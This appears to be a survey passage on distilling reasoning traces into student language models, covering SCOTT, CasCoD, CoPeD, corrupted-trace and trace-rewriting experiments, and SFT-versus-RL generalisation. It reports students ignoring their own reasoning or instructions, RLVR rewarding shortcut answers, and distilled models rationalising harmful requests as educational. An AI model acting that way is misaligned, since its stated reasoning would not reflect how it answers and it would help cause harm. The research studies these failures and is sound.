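A student trained on questions, traces and answers can learn to write the trace and the answer as two unrelated pieces of text if it can predict the answer from the question alone. Several groups have altered the training traces, either to prevent this or to find out how much the traces matter. Students can learn a good deal from traces full of wrong steps if the steps follow a sensible order. On arithmetic, they learn very little from answers without traces.

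### Making the student read its own explanation

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SCOTT*, give two reasons why a student might ignore its trace. First, the teacher's explanations are often empty. Of the 100 GPT-3 explanations they examined, 42% added nothing to the question and 37% did not justify the answer. Second, questions often contain clues to their answers. In an example from Dai, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Student's Reasoning Generalizability through Cascading Decomposed CoTs Distillation*, someone brings a swimsuit to a ski resort, and the correct explanation among the options is "To swim in a heated pool". A model can pick it by matching "swim" to "swimsuit".

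SCOTT addresses both problems. (Its traces are only a sentence or two long, since it predates large reasoning models.) The teacher, a 20-billion-parameter model, sees the correct answer and has to explain it. Asked why someone with back pain would not enjoy picking strawberries, it wrote that the back is part of the body and not a fruit. To get something more relevant, SCOTT compares the teacher's predictions under the correct answer $a^*$ with its predictions under a wrong or missing answer $a'$, and chooses each token by

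$$t_i = \arg\max_t \left[\log P(t \mid q, a^*, t_{<i}) + \log \frac{P(t \mid q, a^*, t_{<i})}{P(t \mid q, a', t_{<i})}\right]$$

The second term favours tokens that become more likely when the teacher is given the correct answer. Suppose the correct answer is no, and "fruit" has a probability of 0.3 whichever answer the teacher is given. Its score is log 0.3, or −1.20. If "support" has a probability of 0.2 when the answer given is no and 0.05 when it is yes, its score is log 0.2 + log 4, or −0.22, which is higher. With this method, the teacher generated the explanation that the spine supports the body, so a person with back pain couldn't pick strawberries. On a set of yes-or-no questions, human annotators judged that 63% of such explanations supported the answer, compared with 48% of ordinary ones.

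For the student, SCOTT adds a counterfactual loss. The teacher writes an explanation $r'$ for a wrong answer $a'$, and the student has to give that wrong answer after reading the explanation:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{counterfactual}} = -\sum_{i} \log P(a'_i \mid q, r', a'_{<i})$$

The loss here covers only the answer tokens, so the student does not learn to write false explanations. Suppose the explanation is that picking strawberries is gentle exercise and eases back pain, which leads to the answer "yes". A student that has learned to answer "no" from the question alone might give "yes" a probability of 5%, for a loss of 3.0. A student that follows the explanation might give "yes" a probability of 90%, for a loss of 0.1. Training on the sum of this loss and the ordinary one therefore rewards the student for using the explanation.

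SCOTT marks every training example as factual or counterfactual, which leaves a loophole on yes-or-no questions. The wrong answer is always the opposite one, so a student could satisfy both losses by answering from the question alone and flipping the answer whenever the counterfactual marker appears. This doesn't work with five options, where the wrong answer is chosen at random from four.

The 3-billion-parameter students did not rely entirely on the loophole. When Wang and colleagues replaced half the tokens in the students' explanations at random, accuracy fell more after counterfactual training, even on a true-or-false dataset. With intact explanations, these students were about as accurate as those trained with other kinds of distillation. Students trained on human explanations were slightly more accurate, but their answers depended little on the explanations they wrote. On one dataset,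 the same corruption lowered their accuracy by only 1.1 points.

Wang and colleagues take that last result as a sign that these students exploited spurious correlations. But the students may instead have known the answers, since the questions were mostly about everyday facts. Larger students were more accurate and depended less on their explanations, which fits either view. SCOTT made students depend more on their explanations, but its experiments did not change the problems, so they can't show whether the students stopped using shortcuts.

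Showing the teacher the answer also has a drawback. *HEAL* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses the answer to help a teacher with problems it can't otherwise solve, but warns that the teacher may then write a "cheating" trace that jumps to the known result. Its filter scores each step by dividing its perplexity (how surprising it is) by the teacher's remaining uncertainty about the answer. A step with a perplexity of 8 and a remaining uncertainty of 0.1 scores 80, while a routine step with a perplexity of 1.5 and a remaining uncertainty of 2 scores 0.75. The filter discards the fifth of traces with the highest peak scores. This should catch many cheating traces, but a real insight is also surprising and settles the answer, so the filter probably removes some of the best traces too.

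### Separating the trace from the answer

Dai and colleagues found that a student trained on reasoning traces beat one trained on answers alone on familiar tasks but did worse on unfamiliar ones, where traces should help most if they teach students to reason. They trained one copy of LLaMA2-7B on ChatGPT's reasoning for BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) and another on the answers alone, then tested both on held-out BBH questions and four other sets of mostly multiple-choice questions. The copy trained on reasoning scored slightly higher on BBH (54.2% against 51.5%) but much lower on the other four sets, averaging 38.8% against 47.4%.

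Their explanation is that a distilled student settles on a "preset answer" as soon as it has read the question, which then distorts its reasoning. Their method, CasCoD, splits training into two tasks. The student learns to write the trace $r$ from the question, with the answer removed, and separately learns to give the answer $a$ from the question and trace together:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CasCoD}} = (1-\alpha)\,\ell(q, r) + \alpha\,\ell(q \oplus r,\, a)$$

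Here $\ell$ is the usual next-token loss, $\oplus$ joins two texts, and $\alpha$ is 0.3 in the best version. CasCoD averaged 47.2% on the unfamiliar tasks, matching answer-only training, and beat it on BBH by 7.9 points.

CasCoD improves substantially on standard distillation, but the explanation for the improvement is doubtful. The probability of a trace followed by an answer is the probability of the trace times the probability of the answer given the trace. Standard distillation therefore already minimises $\ell(q, r) + \ell(q \oplus r, a)$. The answer comes after the trace, so it isn't part of the student's input when the student learns to write the trace. Apart from the weights on these two terms, CasCoD changes little except that it leaves a fixed phrase before the answer out of the loss. The weights don't seem to explain the improvement either, because CasCoD beat standard distillation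 on unfamiliar tasks at every weight that Dai and colleagues tried.

The CasCoD paper's test for preset answers gives little support to the explanation that CasCoD frees the reasoning from them. The test compared each student's immediate answer with the one it gave after reasoning. On one of the unfamiliar sets, the standard student's reasoned answer was right 20.3% of the time when its immediate answer was wrong, and 47.5% of the time when its immediate answer was right. For the CasCoD student, the figures were 26.7% and 57.4%. Both figures were higher, so the CasCoD student reasoned better, but the gap between them also grew, from 27 to 31 points, and it grew on all four sets. If CasCoD had freed the reasoning from preset answers, the gap should have narrowed.

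A simpler reason why answers alone did so well is that LLaMA2-7B already did worse when it wrote out its reasoning. Before any fine-tuning, it averaged 26.2% on the four unfamiliar sets when the examples in its prompt contained only answers, and 17.4% when they included reasoning. The gap between answer-only training and standard distillation is also about nine points, so distillation may have left an existing weakness in place more than it created one.

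*Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation* (Xie, Yao and colleagues, 2025) introduces CoPeD, a method that also trains the student to correct mistakes. The teacher writes a correct and an incorrect trace for each question. In one task, the student writes the correct trace, then "the rationale is right", then the answer. In the other, it reads the incorrect trace followed by "the rationale is wrong", and has to write the correct one. The student therefore never practises giving an answer after a bad trace, whereas SCOTT trains its student to follow the bad trace to a wrong answer.

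CoPeD also gives more weight to examples whose trace seems to support the answer. For each example, it adds up the loss on the trace, the loss on the answer and the absolute difference between the two. That sum looks elaborate but always equals twice the larger loss. If $m_i$ is the larger loss for example $i$, the example's weight is therefore

$$w_i = \frac{e^{-2m_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-2m_j/\tau}}$$

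where the temperature $\tau$ controls how much the weights differ. If the trace has a loss of 1.0, the example gets the same weight whether the answer's loss is 0.05 or 1.0. The formula can't detect the shortcut either, because a student that predicts the answer from the question will have a low answer loss however bad the trace is.

The table compares the methods on LLaMA2-7B. The two groups ran their experiments separately, and "other four" is the average for the unfamiliar sets.

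| Training | Dai and colleagues: BBH | Other four | Xie and colleagues: BBH | Other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 51.5 | 47.4 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Standard distillation | 54.2 | 38.8 | 58.5 | 40.7 |
| SCOTT | 42.4 | 27.9 | 43.1 | 28.7 |
| CasCoD | 59.4 | 47.2 | 60.2 | 47.3 |
| CoPeD | Not tested | Not tested | 69.8 | 48.7 |

CoPeD's advantage is mainly on BBH, the set used for training. On the unfamiliar sets, it is barely ahead of CasCoD and only about a point above what Dai and colleagues got by training on answers alone. With Mistral-7B as the student, CoPeD did better on BBH, but CasCoD did better on the unfamiliar sets (59.4% against 57.7%). Language models rated 81% of CoPeD's BBH traces as supporting the student's own answer, compared with 77% for CasCoD and 74% for standard distillation.

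SCOTT's poor results may partly reflect how Dai and colleagues implemented it. SCOTT uses the teacher's token probabilities to choose the teacher's words, but they used ChatGPT as the teacher and mention only the counterfactual data when they describe their version. Even so, in their test SCOTT's traces were slightly less informative about the student's answers than those from standard distillation, although SCOTT is meant to make them more informative.

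None of these papers compares its method with RLVR.

### Correct answers after incorrect traces

Training students on deliberately wrong traces is a direct way to test whether the content of a trace matters. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) did this in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, using three datasets of questions that can be answered from an accompanying text. CoTemp has questions about events that overlap in time, MARCO has real search queries with web pages, and bAbI tests simple deductions from short stories.

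The traces were built with rules, so it was known which ones were correct. One CoTemp question asks where else a man worked during his time at Haigazian University, from 1965 to 1966. The answer is the History Museum of Armenia, where he worked from 1964 to 1975. A correct trace names the relation between the two periods ("during") and quotes the fact about the museum. An incorrect trace names another relation and quotes an irrelevant fact, such as a job he held in 1959. Both traces are paired with the correct answer, the museum, in training.

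The table gives the percentage of correct final answers after each kind of training.

| Dataset | Student | Answers only | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTemp | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
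| bAbI | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

Correct traces beat incorrect ones in four of the seven rows, by between 3 and 8 points. Incorrect traces did clearly better only with the two small students on CoTemp. They also did better with Qwen on bAbI, but by only three questions out of 376. The results show that a student can learn to answer correctly after writing incorrect reasoning, but they do not show that the correctness of the traces is irrelevant.

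The clearest example is bAbI, where students trained on incorrect traces never cited the right facts at test time, yet Qwen still answered 95% of the questions correctly. It could do this because the questions don't require a trace, as the students trained on answers alone show. Results on the other two datasets are harder to interpret. On CoTemp, students whose training traces always quoted the wrong fact still quoted the right one 57% and 74% of the time. On MARCO, students trained on incorrect traces found the right passage more often than those trained on correct traces.

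Bhambri and colleagues also tested whether students trained on incorrect traces are more likely to answer correctly when their trace is correct. The chi-square statistics were 0.34 for Qwen and 2.93 for Llama, both below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. They conclude that trace and answer are independent, but failing to find a relationship doesn't prove there is none, and 2.93 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.09. These students had also learned from thousands of examples that paired a wrong trace with a right answer. That training should itself make trace and answer independent, and the result may not hold for students trained on correct traces.

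More surprisingly, students trained on correct traces did worse on CoTemp than students trained on answers alone. A likely reason is that the traces state the relation, such as "during", without comparing the dates, so the student has to guess the relation before using it. Students with 1 to 2 billion parameters trained on correct traces named the right relation less than half the time, and a wrong guess could then lead them to a wrong answer.

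DeepSeek-R1's traces do contain working, and in a further CoTemp experiment, training on them gave the highest accuracy for every student except Qwen3-8B. Bhambri and colleagues' rule-built traces gave the lowest, even though they were correct by construction. But in a study, 100 people rated the rule-built traces higher for ease of understanding and consistency, at 4.6 to 4.9 out of 5, compared with 3.3 to 3.5 for R1's traces.

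### Wrong steps and steps in the wrong order

Mathematics is a better test, because few models can solve competition problems without writing out their working. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model. They then repeated the training with damaged traces. In some, they changed the content, for example by replacing digits with random ones. In others, they changed what they call the structure, meaning how the steps follow from one another. To do this, they had another model split each trace at every check, backtrack or change of direction, then deleted, shuffled or replaced the pieces. They did not change the tidy solution that follows the thinking.

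The average below covers four mathematics benchmarks, and the last column gives the share of the improvement from correct traces that remained.

| Training traces | AIME 2024 | Average | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 16.7 | 54.2 | |
| Correct | 40.0 | 66.3 | 100% |
| Wrong final answers | 30.0 | 63.1 | 73% |
| "Wait" and similar phrases removed | 33.3 | 63.0 | 72% |
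| 70% of digits randomised | 30.0 | 62.0 | 64% |
| All digits randomised | 0.0 | 2.7 | None |
| All steps shuffled | 23.3 | 56.1 | 16% |
| All thinking deleted | 13.3 | 49.5 | None |
| All steps taken from other problems | 10.0 | 44.5 | None |

Li and colleagues print 56.7 as the average before training, but their four scores average 54.2. With that correction, shuffled traces still helped slightly.

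They conclude that the content of individual steps has minimal impact, which is too strong, since even the milder content changes remove between a quarter and a third of the improvement. The exact shares are uncertain because two of the four benchmarks have only 30 and 40 problems, but the difference between damaged content and damaged order is too large to be explained by the small benchmarks. The published version, *Language Models Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, 2025), makes the weaker claim that wrong content still allows significant gains, while broken structure yields smaller gains or does harm.

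In the digit experiment, accuracy barely falls when 70% of digits are randomized but collapses at 100%, which could be explained by how often the correct digit still appears. At 70%, the correct digit survives in 30% of positions and is drawn by chance in another 7%, so it appears 37% of the time, compared with 7% for each wrong digit. A student that learned these frequencies perfectly would still rank the correct digit first by a factor of five. When every digit is random, all ten are equally likely, and the student learns to write random numbers. The student tolerated noise around the right content, but the experiment did not test consistently wrong content, such as a rule misapplied in the same way every time.

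Traces with wrong final answers have a similar limitation. A trace can be mostly sound and go wrong near the end, and Li and colleagues do not report how many steps were mistaken.

The shuffled traces are more informative because every step is still correct and about the right problem. The student trained on them wrote even longer responses, with more phrases like "Wait", than the one trained on intact traces. Over 92% of its responses began with a phrase like "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider, and it referred to calculations it had never done. Copying the style of a reasoning model raised its score by about two points.

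Replacing steps with ones from other problems did more damage, but this changes the content as well as the structure. A step about counting combinations, for example, is wrong in a geometry solution. Training on only the polished solutions, with all the thinking deleted, made the student worse than it was before training. Short solutions from a public dataset did even more harm, lowering the average to 43.8. Correct content without the search that led to it did not help this student, which was already good at short solutions.

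### Traces that students can't learn from

Traces with correct content in the right order may still not teach a student well. Companies that sell access to reasoning models often don't want others to distil them, so Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, looked for ways to make traces useless for training without making them wrong. The teacher was DeepSeek's distilled 7B model. They told a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to rewrite the teacher's traces in an "esoteric, formal, and densely technical lexicon". The table shows the accuracy of three students after training on the original traces, the rewritten ones, or the final answers alone.

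| Student | GSM8K: original | Rewritten | Answers only | MATH: original | Rewritten | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 30.1 | 5.9 | 4.2 | 8.2 | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.7 | 8.6 | 5.2 | 15.4 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74.9 | 13.6 | 6.1 | 44.2 | 13.7 | 10.4 |

Rewriting removed most of the benefit of the traces. The rewritten traces were not less accurate, so this result can't be set against the Berkeley result of Li and colleagues as proof that content matters. The rewriter corrected some of the teacher's mistakes, which raised the teacher's accuracy by about 3 points on GSM8K and 22 on MATH. A judge model also rated the rewritten traces nearly as coherent as the originals (3.90 against 3.97 out of 5).

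The wording is the likelier cause. In SFT, the tokens to which the student assigns the lowest probability have the most influence, and here many of those would have been obscure words. The student also has to write in the same style at test time, which must be hard for a one-billion-parameter model. However, when Ma and colleagues asked the teacher to solve the problems in the obscure style from the start, the accuracy of students trained on its traces was within 3% of normal, which doesn't fit this explanation well. Perhaps the 7B teacher mostly ignored the instruction, or the rewriter also merged or dropped steps, which would damage the structure as well as the wording.

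On GSM8K, students trained on answers alone did far worse than those trained on ordinary traces, but Dai and colleagues' answer-only student outperformed its distilled counterpart on unfamiliar tasks. The type of question probably explains the difference. A model can often answer a multiple-choice question about school science in one step, but few small models can do several sums without writing anything down. This agrees with the trace-cutting experiments, in which answers depended more on the trace when the task required it.

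Agents that operate websites show a similar pattern. Lù and Reddy (2026), in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on the actions and reasoning in 2,322 records of tasks that Gemini 3 Pro completed successfully. The model's success rate on a benchmark of 381 web tasks rose from 31.0% to 41.5%. Training on the same records without the reasoning raised it to only 33.6%, so about three-quarters of the improvement depended on the reasoning.

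Gemini 3 Pro succeeded more often at generating these records when Lù and Reddy reduced its thinking budget. They suggest that concise reasoning may also be easier for a student to learn from.

Their study also provides some evidence that wrong content does harm. When they skipped the filter and added 677 failed attempts to the training data, the student's success rate fell from 41.5% to 37.0%. With 381 tasks, this 4.5-point drop could be chance, while the 7.9-point drop from removing the reasoning probably is not. A failed attempt on a website also differs from a wrong digit, because one bad click can make every later step useless as an example.

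### Form, or a procedure for using what the student knows

There are two main ways to interpret a student's tolerance of wrong steps. The student may learn only the form of reasoning, such as its length, its layout and the use of "Wait". Or it may already be able to do the individual steps, and learn from the traces when to try something, check it and go back. In the second case, a wrong digit does little harm because the student isn't learning arithmetic from the trace.

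The Berkeley experiments support the second interpretation, at least for a 32-billion-parameter model and competition mathematics. Shuffled traces kept the length and the typical phrases but did not work, which suggests that form is not enough. Removing the phrases eliminated only about a quarter of the improvement, so they are probably not essential. Li and colleagues also got similar scores when they updated less than 5% of the model's parameters, which suggests that the student did not have to learn much new mathematics. The ten-example experiments described earlier worked well only on base models that already had strong mathematical training.

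But prior knowledge can't explain every case. Bhambri and colleagues describe companion work in which their group trained models from scratch on mazes, using the steps of a search algorithm as traces. Accuracy held up even when the group swapped the traces between problems, and the pattern persisted after reinforcement learning. The models presumably learned to solve mazes from the solutions in the training data, which would make the traces unnecessary, as on bAbI.

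An experiment can separate the two interpretations only if it controls what the student knows before it sees any traces. None of the studies above varied that knowledge independently of the traces, but an invented operation would make this possible. Let a ★ b mean 2a + b, so that 3 ★ 4 is 10. Worked from left to right, 3 ★ 4 ★ 5 is then 10 ★ 5, or 25. One copy of a model would practice single uses of ★ until it made no mistakes, while another copy did the same amount of unrelated arithmetic. Both would then train on traces showing how to solve long chains of ★, including checks and corrections. The result of each step would stay in the text but not count toward the loss, so the traces could teach the procedure without teaching the operation. A second pair of models would get the same traces with the steps shuffled.

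| What students learn from traces | Drilled, ordered traces | Drilled, shuffled traces | Not drilled, ordered traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the form | Some improvement | About the same improvement | Little or none |
| A procedure for using existing knowledge | Large improvement | Little improvement | Little or none |

The test problems should have longer chains than the training problems, and some should contain an irrelevant number, so that a student can't succeed by copying the layout. The experimenters could also test whether traces can supply knowledge by putting the correct results back into the loss for the undrilled copy. If it then learned to solve the chains, it must have learned the operation from the traces. Another set of traces could consistently use the wrong rule, a + 2b instead of 2a + b. A student that learned content from these traces would answer 21 to 3 ★ 4 ★ 5, while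 one that relied on its earlier drill would still answer 25.

The same setup would allow a fair comparison with RLVR. The undrilled copy would almost never get a chain right, so GRPO would have almost no correct chains to reinforce. The drilled copy would sometimes succeed by trial and error. If GRPO brought it to the same accuracy as training on the ordered traces did, the teacher's traces would not have been necessary to reach that accuracy.

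## Transfer to tasks outside the training data

One of the main arguments for reinforcement learning is that it improves models on a wider range of tasks than imitation does. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu et al., 2025) argues that SFT makes a model better at the tasks in its training data, while reinforcement learning also helps with others. Three later studies dispute this, showing that students trained on good traces often improve at tasks they never practised. Two of them also report SFT runs that did about as well as reinforcement learning, or better, but the successful runs in both studies used traces from a model that had already undergone reinforcement learning on the same problems.

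Chu and colleagues trained models on tasks involving text or images, then changed the instructions or the appearance of the task. Models trained only with supervised fine-tuning did well on the original tasks but often failed on the changed ones. Models that were then trained with reinforcement learning did better on the changed tasks.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan and colleagues trained models only on mathematics and tested them on other subjects. Reinforcement learning (RL) helped with other reasoning tasks and with tasks that need little reasoning, while supervised fine-tuning often made models worse at the second kind. The RL-trained models also stayed closer to the base model, which may be why they kept more of its abilities.

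### A shortcut learned from fixed instructions

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, investigated why SFT fails when the instructions change. They used one of Chu and colleagues' tasks, a card game in which the player combines the values of four cards, using each once, to make 24. In training, a jack, queen or king is always worth 10, so a jack, 2, 3 and 4 give 10 × 3 − 2 − 4 = 24. In one test, face cards are worth 5. The old formula then gives 9, and a correct one is 4 × (5 + 3 − 2). After SFT on 10,000 correct answers without reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct won 71% of ordinary games and none with the new value.

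Lin and colleagues also tested Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The training prompts always called the four moves up, down, left and right. Qwen2.5-7B learned to solve 98% of these puzzles, but it solved none when the prompt renamed the moves, for example to 1, 2, 3 and 4. The researchers then built a version in which the prompt gave the new names but the program accepted only the old ones. The model solved 93% of these puzzles, which shows that it could still play Sokoban but kept using the old names despite the instructions.

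Imitation created this shortcut. Because the names never changed in training, the models could predict every answer without using the names in the prompt. Early in training, they mostly used new names when the prompt specified them, but they gradually stopped doing so as training continued.

Lin and colleagues fixed this by naming the moves with four random words in each training example, so that the model could no longer succeed by ignoring the instructions. They also tried replacing the bare answers with reasoning traces. The table gives the percentage of puzzles that Qwen2.5-7B solved. In the renamed version, the moves were \*, &, 1 and M.

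| Training | Original puzzles | Moves renamed | Two boxes | Two boxes, larger grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 98 | 0 | 35 | 19 |
| SFT on answers, varied names | 91 | 84 | 33 | 9 |
| SFT on traces | 100 | 22 | 57 | 28 |
| SFT on traces, varied names | 100 | 100 | 58 | 40 |
| Brief SFT, then GRPO | 90 | 55 | 36 | 10 |

Varying the names fixed the problem with instructions but didn't help with harder puzzles, whereas training on traces did. When the training data had both varied names and traces, SFT beat reinforcement learning in every column of the results table. SFT also did better in most versions of the card game. One exception was the version with five cards instead of four, where Llama won 37% of games after reinforcement learning and 23% after SFT.

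However, the comparison favors SFT, because its best run trained on varied names and Lin and colleagues report no reinforcement learning run that did. Llama also learned the training task poorly with reinforcement learning, solving only 43% of the original Sokoban puzzles afterward, so its results are weak evidence about how well the training transfers.

The traces came from Qwen3-8B, which Lin and colleagues had first trained with reinforcement learning on each game. They sampled 16 responses to each question and trained the students on the correct ones. This is good evidence that SFT can pass on a skill in a form that transfers, but the teacher's reinforcement learning also contributed to the result.

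Training on traces alone did not always remove the shortcut. After SFT on traces with fixed names, Llama still solved 32% of the fake puzzles, compared with 90% after SFT on answers. Qwen solved 3% after SFT on traces, compared with 93% after SFT on answers. After reinforcement learning with fixed names, Qwen solved 90% of the original puzzles but none of the fake ones, so this training did not produce the shortcut in Qwen.

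### Three kinds of causal query

Since traces make so much difference, comparing two methods can be misleading when only one of them uses traces. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares RLVR, in which the model reasons before answering, with SFT on answers alone. The questions are about systems of ten yes-or-no variables that influence one another. The prompt gives all the probabilities, so the model can answer by doing the right calculation, without any knowledge of the world.

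The questions come in three kinds. An invented example with three variables illustrates them. Half of a hospital's patients are severely ill, and doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. The recovery rates are as follows.

| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 60% | 20% |
| Mild | 90% | 80% |

An associational query is about what we can infer from an observation, such as how likely a patient is to recover given that they were treated. Severe cases make up 80% of treated patients (0.4 out of 0.5), so the probability is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66.

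An interventional query is a question about what would happen if someone changed the system, such as what fraction of patients would recover if doctors treated everyone. Treatment would then not depend on severity, so half of the treated patients would be severe cases, and the answer is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75.

A counterfactual query asks how a case would have turned out under different circumstances, such as how likely a patient who did not recover would have been to recover with treatment. Of all patients, 17% were treated and did not recover, 8% were untreated severe cases who did not recover, and 8% were untreated mild cases who did not recover, for a total of 33%. The chance is zero for the treated patients, because treatment has already failed. It is 60% for the untreated severe cases and 90% for the untreated mild ones, assuming, as Lu and colleagues do, that among patients with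 equally severe illness, recovery without treatment is independent of recovery with it. The answer is (0.08 × 0.6 + 0.08 × 0.9)/0.33, or about 0.36.

Lu and colleagues trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-Instruct on 8,000 questions of each kind. An answer counts as correct if it is within 0.01 of the true probability. The table shows each copy's accuracy on the kind of question it was trained on.

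| Query | Parameters | Reasoning, before training | After RLVR | After SFT on answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 3B | 16.5 | 50.0 | 56.4 |
| Interventional | 7B | 51.0 | 90.4 | 58.2 |
| Interventional | 32B | 89.4 | 97.4 | 69.8 |
| Associational | 3B | 7.2 | 26.3 | 36.0 |
| Associational | 7B | 18.6 | 57.4 | 40.4 |
| Associational | 32B | 58.7 | 78.0 | 48.0 |
| Counterfactual | 3B | 3.7 | 7.0 | 10.7 |
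| Counterfactual | 7B | 7.3 | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Counterfactual | 32B | 11.0 | 16.4 | 18.1 |

RLVR was the better method by a wide margin for the two larger models on interventional and associational queries. It was worse in all other cases, though by less than two points for the larger models on counterfactual queries.

Much of RLVR's advantage over SFT came from letting the model reason at all. On interventional queries, the 32B model scored 89.4% with reasoning and no further training, almost 20 points above the copy trained with SFT on answers. RLVR added only another eight points. Reasoning also helped mainly on complicated questions. When at most two variables were relevant, the 32B model got nearly every interventional question right after either kind of training. When five or more were relevant, it scored 86% after RLVR and 22% after SFT.

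The 3B model gained little from reasoning because its calculations were seldom correct. In a sample of 80 responses to one kind of query, the share that contained no calculation rose from 36% before RLVR to 80% afterward. Similarly, a model trained with RLVR in the Stanford experiments stopped writing out its working on matrix puzzles. Unlike that model, the 3B model couldn't reliably find the answer without its working.

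The counterfactual results suggest that RLVR reinforced a shortcut. In most of the counterfactual questions, the observation or the intervention makes no measurable difference to the answer, so a model can ignore it and still be right. Lu and colleagues filtered out these questions for their main results, which left 712 of the 8,000 test questions. The 7B model trained with RLVR scored 66.2% on all 8,000 but 13.6% on the 712. The training questions probably had the same mixture. If so, RLVR mostly rewarded answers that didn't require counterfactual reasoning. Lu and colleagues read a sample of the responses and found no attempt at the proper method.

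Results from training on one kind of query and testing on another also give little support to the claim that SFT only memorises. The table shows accuracy for the 7B models.

| Trained on | Tested on | After RLVR | After SFT on answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | Interventional | 90.4 | 58.2 |
| Associational | Interventional | 87.5 | 60.7 |
| Associational | Associational | 57.4 | 40.4 |
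| Interventional | Associational | 39.7 | 34.7 |

RLVR scored higher than SFT after every switch in query type. But SFT on associational queries prepared models for interventional queries at least as well as SFT on interventional queries did. When models trained on interventional queries were tested on associational ones, RLVR dropped almost 18 points and SFT about six. SFT started from a lower level, but it did not lose more than RLVR when the query type changed. Neither method is distillation, because the SFT models were trained without reasoning traces.

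### Longer training and better traces

Huan and colleagues' result is more directly about distillation, since their SFT data were responses from a larger model. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that such experiments often stop too early. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematics problems with correct traces from Qwen3-32B. After one pass through the data, much as in Huan and colleagues' experiment, mathematics scores had risen substantially, but programming and science scores had risen little and the model had become worse at following instructions.

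Over eight passes through the training data, scores on many of the other benchmarks fell at first, then recovered and ended above the base model's. The model's responses became much longer during the decline and shorter again during the recovery. Early on, the model often explored one unproductive path after another, but later it reached more correct answers with less exploration. This suggests that a student copies the length and hesitation of its teacher's traces before it learns to use them.

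Repeating examples helped even when the number of updates was held fixed. In one comparison, Ren and colleagues trained one copy of the model on 2,500 examples eight times and another on 20,000 examples once, both with 32 examples per update. The copy trained on fewer examples scored 59.9% on the science questions in GPQA Diamond, against 46.8% for the other, and also did better at programming and on AIME 2024. If SFT generalised badly because it encourages memorisation, repetition should have made generalisation worse. Scores did fall when they trained for 16 passes at a high, constant learning rate, but they fell on all the tasks, including mathematics.

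The content of the training data mattered a great deal. The table shows the 14B model's scores after eight passes over each dataset. NuminaMath, a public collection of competition problems and solutions, is used here as the low-quality data. Countdown is a game where players combine numbers to reach a target.

| Training data | AIME 2024 | Programming | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro | Following instructions |
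|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 61.8 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics traces | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.4 | 68.9 |
| The same, without the thinking | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 69.1 | 71.7 |
| NuminaMath solutions | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 59.0 | 52.8 |
| Countdown traces | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 65.4 | 61.3 |

Because this was a base model, part of any improvement may come from learning to answer questions at all. The third row gives a rough estimate of that part, because its responses came from the same teacher and led to the same answers. Training on them produced only about a fifth of the full traces' gain on GPQA Diamond, but more than half of the gain on MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge in many subjects. On programming and science, most of the benefit depended on the thinking.

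Most surprisingly, training on traces from Countdown, a simple number game, raised the model's science score by nine points, although the traces contain no science. This may be because the student learned when to check a result or try something else, and could apply that skill to subjects it already knew. The experiments on shuffled traces also suggested that students learn a procedure for using existing knowledge.

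It also implies that the student must already have the knowledge. Countdown traces raised the AIME score of InternLM2.5-20B, a weaker base model, from 1.7% to only 2.3%, while the 14B Qwen model gained 27 points. Ren and colleagues report that weak models given the same traces gained little or got worse, even in mathematics, and tended to write at length. Researchers who test only small students could therefore conclude that distillation teaches only style, when a more capable student would have learned more.

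After training on mathematics traces, the models also became more willing to help with harmful requests, and their reasoning sometimes described the purpose as educational. This increase was much smaller when the training data left out the thinking.

These experiments show that distillation on mathematics can improve performance on other tasks. They compare only SFT runs, so RLVR on the same problems might have improved performance more.

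### Giving SFT as many attempts as reinforcement learning

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make that comparison in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They point out that experiments usually train SFT models on one solution per problem, while reinforcement learning uses many attempts. To correct for this, they first applied GRPO to Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,400 mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each. The model's average score rose from 42.7 to 50.9 on five mathematics benchmarks, and from 33.8 to 43.8 on 12 benchmarks in other areas, including science, planning and common sense.

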